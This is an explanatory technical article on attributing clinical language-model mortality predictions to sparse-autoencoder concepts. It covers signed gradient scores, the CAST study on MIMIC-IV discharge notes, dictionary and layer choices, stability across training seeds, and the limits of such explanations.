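# Attributing clinical language model predictions to concepts: signed scores, text examples and their limits as explanations

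## What is being explained, and the terms needed

Concept attribution explains a language model's prediction by ideas, such as "acute kidney failure" or "walks without help", where older methods pointed to single words. In medicine, researchers apply it to models that take a patient's notes and return the probability of an event such as readmission or death. It splits the model's internal activity into thousands of units, gives each unit a signed score for how far it raised or lowered the prediction, and names the unit after the text on which it is most active, which produces a ranked list of named concepts. Mu and Chen (2026) produced such lists in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* for models that predict death within 30 days of leaving hospital. They call their method CAST (Concept-guided Artifact Suppression Tuning).

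In an invented example, a discharge note describes a 74-year-old woman who came in with a flare-up of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), spent three days in intensive care, had a temporary kidney injury and went home walking unaided. A model predicts an 8% risk of death within 30 days, and the prediction comes with a list of scored concepts: COPD exacerbation, +0.4; acute kidney failure, +0.2; line break in a medication list, +0.1; independent ambulation, −0.5. The concept names resemble ones that Mu and Chen obtained.

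A doctor could take the last entry to mean that the model has an internal unit for independent walking, that this unit lowered the predicted risk, or that being able to walk protects this woman. The number −0.5 estimates only the effect on the prediction. The name beside it rests on separate evidence, and no analysis of the model can show that being able to walk benefits the patient.

### From a note to a logit

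A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, in this case death or survival within 30 days. The clinical classifiers here use the transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models. Software first cuts the note into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network passes these lists through a stack of layers, and each layer revises every token's list with information from the tokens around it. By the middle of the stack, the numbers for "failure" depend on whether "kidney" or "heart" came before it.

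A token's internal state is its list of numbers at one layer, written $h_t$ for the token at position $t$. In ClinicalBERT, one of the two models in the CAST study, each state has 768 numbers. A note of 4,000 tokens therefore has about three million numbers at each layer, none of which has a name.

Above the last layer the network condenses the token states into one vector for the whole note, and a final linear step turns that vector into a single number, the logit. The logit $s$ and the probability $p$ are two forms of the same quantity:

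$$s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

Concept scores are in logit units, so the change in risk that a given score represents depends on the starting risk. A probability of 50% is a logit of 0, and the woman's 8% is a logit of −2.44. If the −0.5 for independent ambulation is accurate, removing that contribution would raise her logit to −1.94, a risk of about 12.5%. The same half unit would raise a 50% risk to 62%.

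The scores also rely on the gradient of the logit. For each number in each token's state, the gradient gives the rate at which the logit changes as that number changes and the others stay fixed. Software computes all of these rates in one backward pass through the network, which takes little compute. The rates are exact only for very small changes, because the layers above are nonlinear. Mu and Chen use the gradient of the logit rather than that of the probability, which would nearly vanish for confident predictions because the probability curve flattens near 0 and 1. The probability changes at a rate of 0.25 per unit of logit when the risk is 50%, and at a rate of about 0.01 when the risk is 1%.

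### From neurons to latents

Researchers who looked for concepts in single units, or neurons, found many that responded to unrelated things. One much-cited neuron in an image-recognition model responded both to animal faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which networks appear to encode more concepts than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions (*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). A direction is a particular pattern across all the numbers of a state, so many numbers would each contribute a little to representing "heart failure".

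A two-dimensional example shows how this can work and when it fails. A plane can hold only two directions at right angles, but it can hold three arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another. If a state lies two units along the first arrow, a reading along that arrow gives 2, and readings along the other two give −1 each. Setting negative readings to zero recovers the right answer, so three concepts fit in two dimensions. But if all three concepts are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel and the state is zero. This approach works only when few concepts are present at once, so the methods built on it require sparsity.

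In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata reinterpreted the face-and-car neuron as a detector of pointed objects, and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, an early language model. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of that model's neurons. *I Can See Everything*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes a preliminary estimate of roughly 90% for a larger model, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately, and warns against comparing the 1.7% and 90% figures directly. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that understanding some of a neuron's behavior cannot guarantee a complete account of it.

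If Cammarata is right, one reason for looking beyond neurons is weaker. This affects the clinical work less directly, because those neurons sit inside the layers, whereas Mu and Chen analyse the states that pass between layers, and because neither account covers a small clinical model like theirs.

The tool they use is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite a state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. The full set of directions is the dictionary, and each unit of the SAE is a latent. An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns a state into a list of latent activations:

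$$z_t = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h_t - b)\big).$$

It subtracts a fixed offset $b$, compares what is left with one learned pattern per latent (the rows of the matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$), keeps the $K$ largest results and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the state:

$$\hat{h}_t = b + \sum_j z_{t,j}\, d_j .$$

Here $z_{t,j}$ is the activation of latent $j$ at token $t$, and $d_j$ is its decoder direction, the vector that the latent adds to the state. In the plain reading that *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) gives, the SAE selects $K$ vectors out of $n$ and adds them up with weights. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to make the copy as close as possible to the original:

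$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \lVert h_t - \hat{h}_t \rVert_2^2 .$$

Earlier SAEs had no fixed $K$. They zeroed negative values and added a penalty, $\lambda \lVert z_t \rVert_1$, proportional to the sum of the activations. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, preferred TopK because it sets the number of active latents directly and avoids the penalty, which shrinks every positive activation toward zero. This shrinkage would be a nuisance for attribution because each score is proportional to an activation.

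The copy is never perfect. The exact statement is

$$h_t = b + \sum_j z_{t,j}\, d_j + r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the residual, the part of the state that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The classifier's later layers receive the residual along with everything else, so part of a prediction may depend on it, and no latent can take the credit. The loss also contains no term for meaning. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, make the point that this kind of objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that recovering some intended structure is a separate matter. A latent arrives as a number and a direction. "COPD exacerbation" is a label that a person or another language model adds afterwards, from text examples.

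The signed attribution of a latent is its activation at each token multiplied by the rate at which the logit changes along the latent's decoder direction at that token, summed over the note.

### Why score concepts when words are already there

The first explanations of clinical text models highlighted words, and some of these techniques are still widely used. Label attention is common in medical coding, the task of assigning diagnosis codes to a note. It is a part of the model that computes a weight for how relevant each token is to each code, and software can shade the note by these weights. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) use only the model's inputs and outputs. They alter the input many times and estimate how much each word contributed from how the output changes.

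LIME and SHAP run the model again for each altered input, which Wu, Wu and Sun (2024), in *Beyond Label Attention*, consider impractical for notes with thousands of tokens and a very large set of possible codes. Label attention takes little computation, but earlier research that Mu and Chen cite found that attention weights can correlate poorly with a model's output.

The other complaint is that a highlighted word may explain nothing. Wu and colleagues give a case where label attention highlighted the word "and" as evidence for the postoperative wound infection code. A token's state carries information from its neighbours, so this may not be the error it appears to be. When Wu and colleagues decomposed the state at "and" with an SAE, they found a latent that they associate with failure of wound healing.

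They then measured how common such cases are. In 8,000 test notes, they took the function words that label attention had rated highly relevant to a code and checked whether that code was among the ten most closely tied to any latent active on that word. With their best SAE, this was true for 91% of the words. They had tied latents to codes by removing each latent and recording which code probabilities fell, so the result concerns the model's output as well as similarity in meaning. The test is still lenient, because several latents can be strongly active on one word and each adds ten codes.

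Concept labels are also harder to check than highlighted words, which anyone can find in the note. A label is an interpretation, so checking it means going back to the text examples behind it. The concept score is a gradient estimate, as are the scores from some word-highlighting methods, so it needs the same scrutiny.

### Three questions behind one list

The entry "independent ambulation, −0.5" raises three separate questions. The first is what the model represents, and in particular whether some latent is active where notes describe a patient walking unaided and inactive elsewhere. Text examples help answer this. The second is what the output depends on. The direct test is ablation, which means subtracting the latent's contribution from the states, running the remaining layers again and measuring how far the logit moves. The third is a medical question, whether helping this woman to walk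 would lower her chance of dying. She may be walking because she is less ill, so only evidence on patients, such as a trial of early mobilisation, could show that it would.

What a model represents, what affects its prediction and what affects the patient often differ. A model may represent a patient's occupation in a latent that has no influence on the logit. The logit may depend on a line break in the medication list, which has no effect on the patient's lungs. A mention of palliative care may correctly raise the predicted risk even though the care did not cause that risk, since the palliative team may have come because the patient was already dying.

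Lamsiyah and colleagues use sentiment to distinguish representation from dependence. A latent may predict a text's sentiment, steer a model's sentiment, or carry the model's own decision about sentiment, and each claim needs its own test. They write that a useful predictor "need not identify a variable the source model uses". Their scheme covers language models in general and does not address patients. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), an article for clinicians, partly fills that gap. It argues that SAE features can help audit a model after the fact but cannot establish that a recommendation is correct or safe.

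An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model's output depended on, and plausible if it looks right to a clinician. A faithful list may look implausible because it has the line break at the top, and a list headed by COPD may be plausible but wrong about the model.

Each use of "causal" should specify what is affected. A latent is causal for the output if changing its activation changes the logit, whereas a condition or treatment is causal for the patient if changing it changes what happens to the patient. When Mu and Chen call for explanations that expose the concepts that "causally influence predictions", they mean causes of the output. They then ask whether those concepts are medically meaningful, which is a further judgement that ablation cannot settle.

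### The CAST study and its data

Mu and Chen worked with notes from MIMIC-IV, a public research database drawn from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Access requires training and a signed data use agreement. The text collection, *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), contains 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients. Each is a long narrative of why the patient came in, what happened in hospital and what should happen next. Three underscores replace each name, date or other identifier. The older MIMIC-III notes, which Mu and Chen also used to train their SAEs, have bracketed placeholders instead. Such marks are artifacts, patterns of documentation that do not describe the patient's condition, but a model can still pick them up.

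The prediction task comes from *LCD Benchmark* by Yoon, Chen and colleagues, who started from 431,231 admissions and kept the 65,330 that included a stay in intensive care. They then removed patients who died in hospital and patients discharged to a hospice, because death soon after discharge was already expected for the hospice group. That left 49,832 notes from 39,705 patients. The patient died within 30 days of discharge in 1,830 cases (3.7%) and survived in the other 48,002. *CLSGen* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, reports a split of 34,759 notes for training, 7,505 for development and 7,568 for testing. All notes from one patient fall in the same part, so a model cannot score well by recognising a patient from its training data.

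Dates of death come from the Massachusetts state registry, which cannot trace people who moved away. Yoon and colleagues looked at 18 patients who were labeled as survivors but whom their models had marked as likely to die. Three had no recorded date of death, and a physician who reviewed them judged them so ill that the label may be wrong. The models therefore predict whether a death was recorded, which is close to, but not the same as, whether the patient died.

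*CLSGen* attributes the difficulty of the task to long inputs, few deaths and the absence of any direct signal of survival after discharge. A discharge note cannot record whether the patient later died, but some notes record decisions made in expectation of death. Yoon and colleagues searched the notes for phrases such as "comfort care" and "do not resuscitate" because they can strongly signal a poor prognosis. Even so, their best supervised model reached an F1 score of 28.9%, and GPT-4, a model from 2023, reached 32.2%. F1 combines the share of predicted deaths that are correct with the share of actual deaths that the model predicts, and 100% is perfect. At this level of accuracy, many of the predictions that someone will want explained are wrong, and a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction still describes how the model made it.

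Mu and Chen built classifiers on two existing medical language models. ClinicalBERT accepts up to 512 tokens at a time and Clinical-Longformer up to 4,096. The median note in the benchmark has just under 4,000 tokens, so a typical note fills about eight ClinicalBERT windows. Mu and Chen cut each note into overlapping chunks, average the token states within each chunk, combine the chunks with learned weights and apply the final linear step to the result. In ClinicalBERT, the state at the word "worsening" can therefore reflect only the text of its own chunk, and the model can take a correction ten paragraphs later into account only when it combines the chunks.

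Because deaths are rare, they also gave each death more weight in training, in proportion to the imbalance of roughly 27 to 1. This weighting tends to raise the model's raw probabilities. An output of 8% is therefore a score on the model's own scale, and can be read as a patient's chance of dying only after the model's outputs have been checked against observed deaths.

Each SAE in the main experiments has a dictionary of 8,192 latents, more than ten times the 768 numbers in a ClinicalBERT state, and 64 latents are active per token. The SAEs remain fixed while the upper layers of the classifier learn the task, and CAST subtracts the latents labelled as artifacts from the states before those layers receive them. A 4,000-token note yields 256,000 non-zero activations, which the ranked list reduces to a few lines.

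## Choosing the layer and the dictionary of concepts

A concept ranking can include only concepts that have latents in the dictionary. If a model detects a sign of frailty but the SAE has no latent for it, the sign can still affect the prediction through the residual or through latents with other names, but "frailty" will not appear in the ranking. Even very large dictionaries have such gaps. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from Claude 3 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model. The model could name all the London boroughs when asked, but a dictionary of 34 million latents covered only about 60% of them.

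A dictionary's contents depend on the layer it describes, the number of latents, how many can be active at one token, the type of SAE and the training text.

### Layer

The most detailed evidence on layers comes from coded patient records. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) studied FlatASCEND, a small transformer that reads a patient's history as a sequence of events. Each event is one token, such as a drug or a troponin (a blood marker of heart damage) result in the highest fifth. The researchers trained a separate TopK SAE at each of ten points in the network, from the input (layer 0) to the output (layer 9). Each SAE had 3,072 latents, with 16 active per token.

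On INSPECT, a collection of outpatient records, 45.7% of the latents at layer 0 responded to only one kind of token, and the average latent responded to 2.9 kinds. At layer 6, only 0.5% responded to a single kind, and the average rose to 29.9. One layer-6 latent from the MIMIC-IV records was active on high troponin, high white cell counts and electrolyte replacement, and it predicted death better than any other single latent. Another responded to benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, drugs that keep ventilated patients sedated. About 92% of the layer-6 latents on INSPECT drew more than half of their activations from one category, such as laboratory tests or medications. These categories are broad, however, so a latent that mixed high sodium with low haemoglobin would still count as drawing on one category.

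An early layer would therefore give a ranking close to a list of words or codes, which simpler methods can supply. A later layer offers patterns closer to clinical ideas, but they are harder to name, and the SAE copies the states less well. The usual measure of the copy is the variance explained,

$$1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(h-\hat h)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)},$$

which is 1 for a perfect copy. On INSPECT it fell from 1.000 at layer 0 to 0.848 at layer 6 and then recovered slightly, to 0.860 at layer 9. Sainsbury and colleagues describe the same U-shape for MIMIC-IV, but their figures there keep falling, from 0.895 at layer 6 to 0.884 at layer 9.

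Mu and Chen trained SAEs at layers 8 and 11 of their two encoders and also tried layer 4. They conclude that layer 11 has richer clinical content. With a TopK SAE on ClinicalBERT, the share of latents that their labelling pipeline linked to a diagnosis code rises from 55.3% at layer 8 to 57.6% at layer 11, but on Clinical-Longformer it barely changes with TopK and falls with another SAE type. Accuracy does not determine the choice of layer either. The ClinicalBERT classifiers with TopK SAEs reached F1 scores of 30.6% at layer 4, 28.4% at layer 8 and 29.6% at layer 11, each from a single run.

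The choice of layer also limits which of the classifier's layers can be trained. Mu and Chen train only the layers above the SAE. If the lower layers changed too, the dictionary would fit states the model no longer produces.

### How many latents, and how many at once

Sainsbury and colleagues varied both numbers at layer 6 on INSPECT and measured the variance explained:

| Latents in the dictionary | 8 active per token | 16 active per token | 32 active per token |
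|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 0.669 | 0.842 | 0.932 |
| 3,072 | 0.671 | 0.848 | 0.939 |
| 6,144 | 0.672 | 0.851 | 0.941 |

Making the dictionary four times larger adds at most 0.01, while doubling the number of active latents, $K$, adds between 0.09 and 0.18. But a higher $K$ can improve the reconstruction while making the concepts worse. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that, on artificial data built from 128 known directions, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the directions with $K=20$ and only 23.4% with $K=50$. One likely reason is that an SAE with more active latents than there are concepts present can rebuild a state from fragments and mixtures of concepts. In a clinical model nobody knows how many concepts are present at a token, so a setting such as Mu and Chen's $K=64$ is a judgement.

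Mu and Chen tested dictionaries of 4,096 to 16,384 latents and $K$ from 32 to 128, and the AUC stayed between 0.850 and 0.858. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier performed about equally well across these settings, but this is little evidence about the concept list. CAST subtracts only the artifact latents, so the upper layers receive most of the original state whatever the dictionary contains.

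### Type of SAE

A TopK SAE gives every token the same number of active latents. BatchTopK fixes only the average number per token, by keeping the largest activations across a training batch. Suppose the budget is two latents per token and a batch has two tokens: "sepsis", with candidate activations of 9, 7 and 5, and a comma, with 2 and 1. TopK keeps 9 and 7 for "sepsis" and 2 and 1 for the comma. BatchTopK keeps the four largest activations overall (9, 7, 5 and 2), so "sepsis" gains a latent and the comma loses one. At prediction time, a note may arrive alone, so BatchTopK keeps activations above a fixed threshold instead.

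Matryoshka SAEs contain small dictionaries nested inside larger ones. The smallest has to rebuild the state with few latents, which favours general concepts, and the larger ones add detail. Mu and Chen use groups of 512, 2,048 and 8,192 latents, 10,752 in total, so this dictionary is almost a third larger than their TopK one.

The type of SAE can change the ranking of latents. For ClinicalBERT at layer 11, latents for walking and mobility are among the strongest risk-lowering ones with all three types, which Mu and Chen take as a sign of stability. The risk-raising latents they highlight vary more, with palliative care coming from BatchTopK, COPD exacerbation from TopK and metastatic disease from Matryoshka. Each SAE had its own fine-tuned classifier, so the differences may come from the dictionaries, the classifiers or both.

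Some researchers build clinical structure into the SAE. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* that standard SAEs often find latents tied to single tokens, whereas a clinical episode can last for hours and involve many measurements. In their SAE, each latent covers learned time windows and a short list of variables. Four clinicians judged the resulting dictionary plausible. However, training also rewards latents that stay within one organ system, so some of the dictionary's tidiness comes from the design and may not reflect how the model organises information.

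### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when several narrow latents divide up a concept that one latent could have represented. For example, a dictionary with a single heart failure latent might score it +0.6 for a patient, above COPD exacerbation at +0.4. A second dictionary for the same model might have separate latents for heart failure in the past history, fluid overload, and a weak heartbeat on ultrasound, each scoring +0.2. The prediction is the same, but COPD exacerbation now ranks first. Adding up the scores of related latents can fix this, but someone has to decide which latents belong together.

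Feature absorption occurs when a narrow latent takes over part of a broader latent's work. Suppose one latent is active at "type 2 diabetes", "diabetic foot ulcer" and most other mentions of diabetes. Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, implies diabetes. The SAE can therefore save an active latent by giving the ketoacidosis latent a decoder direction that covers both:

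$$d_{\text{ketoacidosis}} \approx u_{\text{acid}} + u_{\text{diabetes}},$$

where each $u$ is the direction of the idea in its subscript. The diabetes latent then stays at zero on the words "diabetic ketoacidosis" and receives no score there, although the state still contains the information. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn for this reason against treating an inactive latent as a sign that information is absent.

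Absorption is easy to miss because the text that most activates the diabetes latent is about diabetes. To detect absorption, a researcher has to search for notes that mention diabetes and check where the latent is inactive.

### Training text

An SAE has a limited number of latents, and when it is trained on general text, many of them represent patterns that rarely occur in medicine. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs for Gemma-2, a family of open models from Google, on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. They compared these with Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs trained on broad text for the same models. The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance, and some of their latents represented specific concepts such as infectious mononucleosis.

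About 183,000 of O'Neill and colleagues' examples came from medical entrance exams, whose questions lack the discharge templates and de-identification marks found in clinical notes. They also put all the examples into one uniform format so that the SAE would not use latents on the structure of the text. That suits a study of medical knowledge, but it would be a mistake in an audit of a clinical classifier, because the line-break and placeholder latents are the ones that reveal reliance on artifacts. Mu and Chen used 120,000 notes from MIMIC-III and 80,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, which are much closer to what their classifiers read.

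A dictionary trained at one hospital may work at another. Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, trained SAEs on CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results from 14,652 patients. They then applied the 4,285 latents, without retraining, to three other patient groups, two of them at outside sites. The latents preserved most of the variance and predictive performance of the original data. These SAEs used embeddings, which condense a whole scan or document into one vector, so the result may not extend to token states, where local templates are more visible.

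### Stability across training runs

Training an SAE again from a different random starting point, or seed, produces a different dictionary, even when every other choice stays the same. Sainsbury and colleagues trained with three seeds on INSPECT and paired the latents of each run with those of the others. They counted a latent as recurring if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its partner's in every pair of runs. This test is fairly generous, since a similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees between the two directions. At layer 6, 21% of the latents recurred, compared with 42% at layer 0.

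If highly ranked latents recurred at the average rate, a top-ten list would keep about two of its entries after retraining. The real figure could be higher, because influential latents may be more stable. Sainsbury and colleagues did not measure whether they are, but they report that the specific latents behind their predictive results varied from seed to seed. Mu and Chen used one seed for all their reported runs, so we cannot tell from their results whether training with another seed would produce a latent for COPD exacerbation.

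A latent that doesn't recur when a new dictionary is trained may still be meaningful, because the new dictionary may split its concept or combine it with another. Hospitals can keep the names constant by sharing one fixed dictionary, as Holland and colleagues did across sites, but training could have produced many others.

### What the latents lose

Sainsbury and colleagues also tested how much information about death survives in the latents. They averaged each latent over a patient's record and fitted a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to the averages. For comparison they did the same with the original states, called dense because almost all of their numbers are non-zero, and with plain counts of each token. The latents and dense states come from layer 6, and the results are AUCs:

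| Records and period | Latents | Dense states | Token counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| MIMIC-IV, full record | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
| eICU, first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| eICU, full record | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.855 |
| INSPECT, first year | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |
| INSPECT, full record | 0.929 | 0.811 | 0.767 |

At 48 hours on MIMIC-IV, the latents did worse than counting tokens. Averaging cannot explain the gap to the dense states, because the average latents determine the average copy exactly:

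$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \hat h_t = b + \sum_j \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t z_{t,j}\Big) d_j ,$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. A linear classifier on the latents can therefore do anything that a linear classifier on the copied states can do. The missing performance must come from information in the residual or from the difficulty of fitting 3,072 inputs instead of 384. The loss varies between datasets. On eICU, which covers 208 hospitals, the gap is only 0.009 and the confidence intervals overlap. The INSPECT result, for death within three years, rests on 41 deaths.

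The full records reverse the order because they leak the outcome. Orders for comfort care, the withdrawal of treatment and the blood results of a dying patient all come shortly before death and almost reveal the outcome. Latents respond well to such distinct events, so they gain most from the leak. The records also contain a token for death. Sainsbury and colleagues excluded it from the token counts but computed the latents and dense states from the full sequence, which may have included it. An AUC of 0.997 on such data does not show that latents capture a patient's risk, and a ranking from the same data would probably put the signs of an expected death at the top.

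Latents did worse with quantities. On the full INSPECT records, they explained 13% of the variation in length of stay, compared with 67% for the dense states. Sainsbury and colleagues suggest that TopK keeps strong signals, such as the presence of a drug, and discards the small activations that encode amounts. Yet the result got worse when they allowed more active latents, which should have preserved more information. At $K=128$ the predictions were worse than always guessing the average, which suggests that overfitting is at least part of the cause.

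Mu and Chen's results on discharge notes support the same conclusion. One of their baselines sums each latent over the note and trains a linear classifier on the sums. With TopK SAEs at layer 11, it reached an AUC of 0.827 on ClinicalBERT and 0.815 on Clinical-Longformer, compared with 0.832 and 0.867 for ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also retrains the upper layers, so part of the gap may come from that retraining rather than from information the latents lose.

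### Checks before ranking

Variance explained is the easiest check, but it treats all variation alike. If a dictionary explains 90% of the variance, the missing 10% may include a faint signal that strongly affects the logit, or it may contain only variation that the classifier does not use. A more direct check is to replace every state with its copy, run the remaining layers and compare the AUC and the individual logits with the originals. If they change substantially, the classifier depends on the residual and the list of latents is incomplete. The list can then include the residual as a separate entry, scored in the same way as a latent.

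Published figures for this check can make an increase in the model's error look small. O'Neill and colleagues use a measure called loss recovered, which places the model's error with the copied states on a scale from 0%, the error when zeros replace the states, to 100%, the error with the original states. Zeroing a layer usually makes the error very large, so the copies can score close to 100% even when they raise the error noticeably. For example, if the error is 0.30 with the original states, 0.33 with the copies and 0.90 with zeros, the loss recovered is 95%, although the copies raise the error by a tenth.

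A researcher should also retrain the SAE with several seeds, recompute the ranking each time for the same classifier and notes, and record which entries reappear. Matching latents by decoder direction alone can miss a concept that has split into several latents, so the researcher should also compare the notes and passages on which the latents are active.

### Neurons as an alternative

The model's own neurons would avoid some of these problems. They are part of the model, so no second training run can replace them. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the state. A latent contributes to the copy in the same way, so the same kind of signed score would apply to neurons, with no reconstruction error.

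Whether neurons have clear enough meanings for this is still disputed. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, presents the case for them as a working hypothesis. In the model studied, Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron sides have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A single job can be broad. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and later "do it yourself". Neel Nanda objects that this definition of a single meaning is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. The objection matters for a clinical list because a reader sees one label beside a score and needs to know which part of the neuron's meaning was active in this patient's note.

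Other work from November 2026 supports part of Cammarata's case. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, reports that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can capture what they do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron added "John" both when the prompt concerned John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerned the Gospel writer, so unrelated inputs led to the same contribution. In about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. In practical tests, neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

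Interpreting a neuron by the words it promotes would need adapting for a mortality classifier, which outputs a single number. The neurons of one layer also account only for what that layer adds to the state, whereas an SAE describes everything accumulated in the state up to that point. A fair comparison would rank neurons and SAE latents for the same clinical classifier and notes, then remove the top entries of each list and check which scores better predicted the change in the logit.

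## Computing a signed attribution for each concept

Given a layer and a dictionary, software can list the active latents at each token of a note. The signed attribution turns these activations into one number per latent for each note.

### The formula

Mu and Chen define the score of latent $j$ in document $x$ as

$$A_j(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{t,j}\,\big\langle \nabla_t s(x),\, d_j\big\rangle .$$

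Here $T$ is the number of tokens, and $z_{t,j}$ and $d_j$ are the latent's activation and decoder direction, as before. The term $\nabla_t s(x)$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the state at token $t$. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and sums the results. This inner product gives the rate at which the logit changes as the state moves along the decoder direction.

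Suppose a state had three numbers, with gradient (0.3, −0.1, 0.2) and decoder direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The inner product would be 0.18 − 0.08 + 0 = +0.10. If the latent's activation at this token is 2.0, the token contributes +0.20. Suppose the latent is active at one other token, where its activation is 1.5 and the inner product is −0.04 because the surrounding text differs. The score for the note is then

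$$A_j = 2.0 \times 0.10 + 1.5 \times (-0.04) = 0.20 - 0.06 = +0.14 .$$

For the woman with COPD, whose predicted risk was 8%, removing this latent should lower the logit from −2.44 to about −2.58, which is a risk of 7.0%.

To compute the scores, software runs the note through the model and keeps the states at the chosen layer. It then backpropagates from the logit to that layer to get the gradients. Multiplying the gradients by the matrix of decoder directions gives an inner product for every token and latent. The software multiplies each inner product by the matching activation and sums the results over tokens. The implementation in *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) follows the same order. The SAE encodes the states after the forward and backward passes, so it does not have to be part of the network during them.

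A latent with zero activation gets a score of zero, however much the logit would change if the concept were present. The score also does not depend on how the SAE splits a contribution between the latent's activation and its decoder vector. Doubling every activation of a latent and halving its decoder vector would not change the score, but it could change a ranking based on activation alone.

### Why the score estimates removal

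Ablation subtracts the latent's vector $z_{t,j}d_j$ from the state at every token, and the exact effect on the logit is

$$\Delta_j(x) = s(h) - s(h - z_j d_j),$$

where $h$ stands for all the token states together and $z_j d_j$ for the latent's vectors at all the tokens. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by its value there, plus the slope times the distance, plus corrections for curvature:

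$$s(h - z_j d_j) = s(h) - \sum_t z_{t,j}\langle \nabla_t s, d_j\rangle + \tfrac{1}{2}q_j + \dots$$

The sum in the middle is $A_j$, and $q_j$ measures how the logit curves along the line from the full state to the state without the latent. Rearranging gives

$$\Delta_j = A_j - \tfrac{1}{2}q_j - \dots$$

The score is therefore accurate when the logit changes almost linearly as the latent's activation falls to zero. If the logit curves strongly, even the sign can be wrong. Suppose the logit depends on one activation as $s = 3z - z^2$, and the activation is 2. The slope there is −1, so the score is −2. But the logit is 2 with the latent and 0 without it, so the latent contributed +2. Such cases are probably uncommon among the latents that Mu and Chen tested, because ranking the latents by score closely matched ranking them by the effect of exact removal.

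CAST computes the gradient on states that already lack the artifact latents, so applying the formula to one of them would estimate the effect of subtracting it a second time. An auditor should leave these latents out of the list, since the prediction did not depend on their contribution.

Removing a latent also leaves the other latents' contributions fixed. If the SAE encoded the altered state again, TopK might select another latent in its place. This does not affect the logit, because the classifier's upper layers receive the altered state directly, without re-encoding. It matters to researchers who trace effects from one SAE to another at the next layer. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) examines this in small language models. On five public pairs of TopK SAEs, zeroing one latent changed which latents the next SAE selected in 74–89% of cases. On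 one pair, first-order predictions of the next SAE's activations had a median relative error of 0.739, which Li reduced to 0.121 by applying the TopK rule again to the predicted values. However, the better predictions of the latents gave worse predictions of the model's preference between singular and plural verbs. Scoring each latent directly against the logit avoids this problem.

### The linear case

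The formula is exact for a classifier that averages the token states and applies one linear step:

$$s = c + \Big\langle w,\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_t h_t \Big\rangle .$$

The gradient is then $w/T$ at every token, and the score reduces to

$$A_j = \bar z_j\,\langle w, d_j\rangle ,$$

where $\bar z_j$ is the latent's average activation over the note. Mu and Chen give the same closed form for a network in which everything above the SAE collapses into one linear map. It needs no backward pass, and it divides the whole logit without remainder:

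$$s = c + \langle w, b\rangle + \sum_j A_j + \langle w, \bar r\rangle .$$

The last term is the contribution of the average residual, $\bar r$. In a nonlinear classifier, the residual's score is $\sum_t \langle \nabla_t s, r_t\rangle$. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) score the residual this way in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. In the small language model they studied, the residual accounted for 1–15% of the variance, and deleting it from the states that pass between layers severely disrupted the model.

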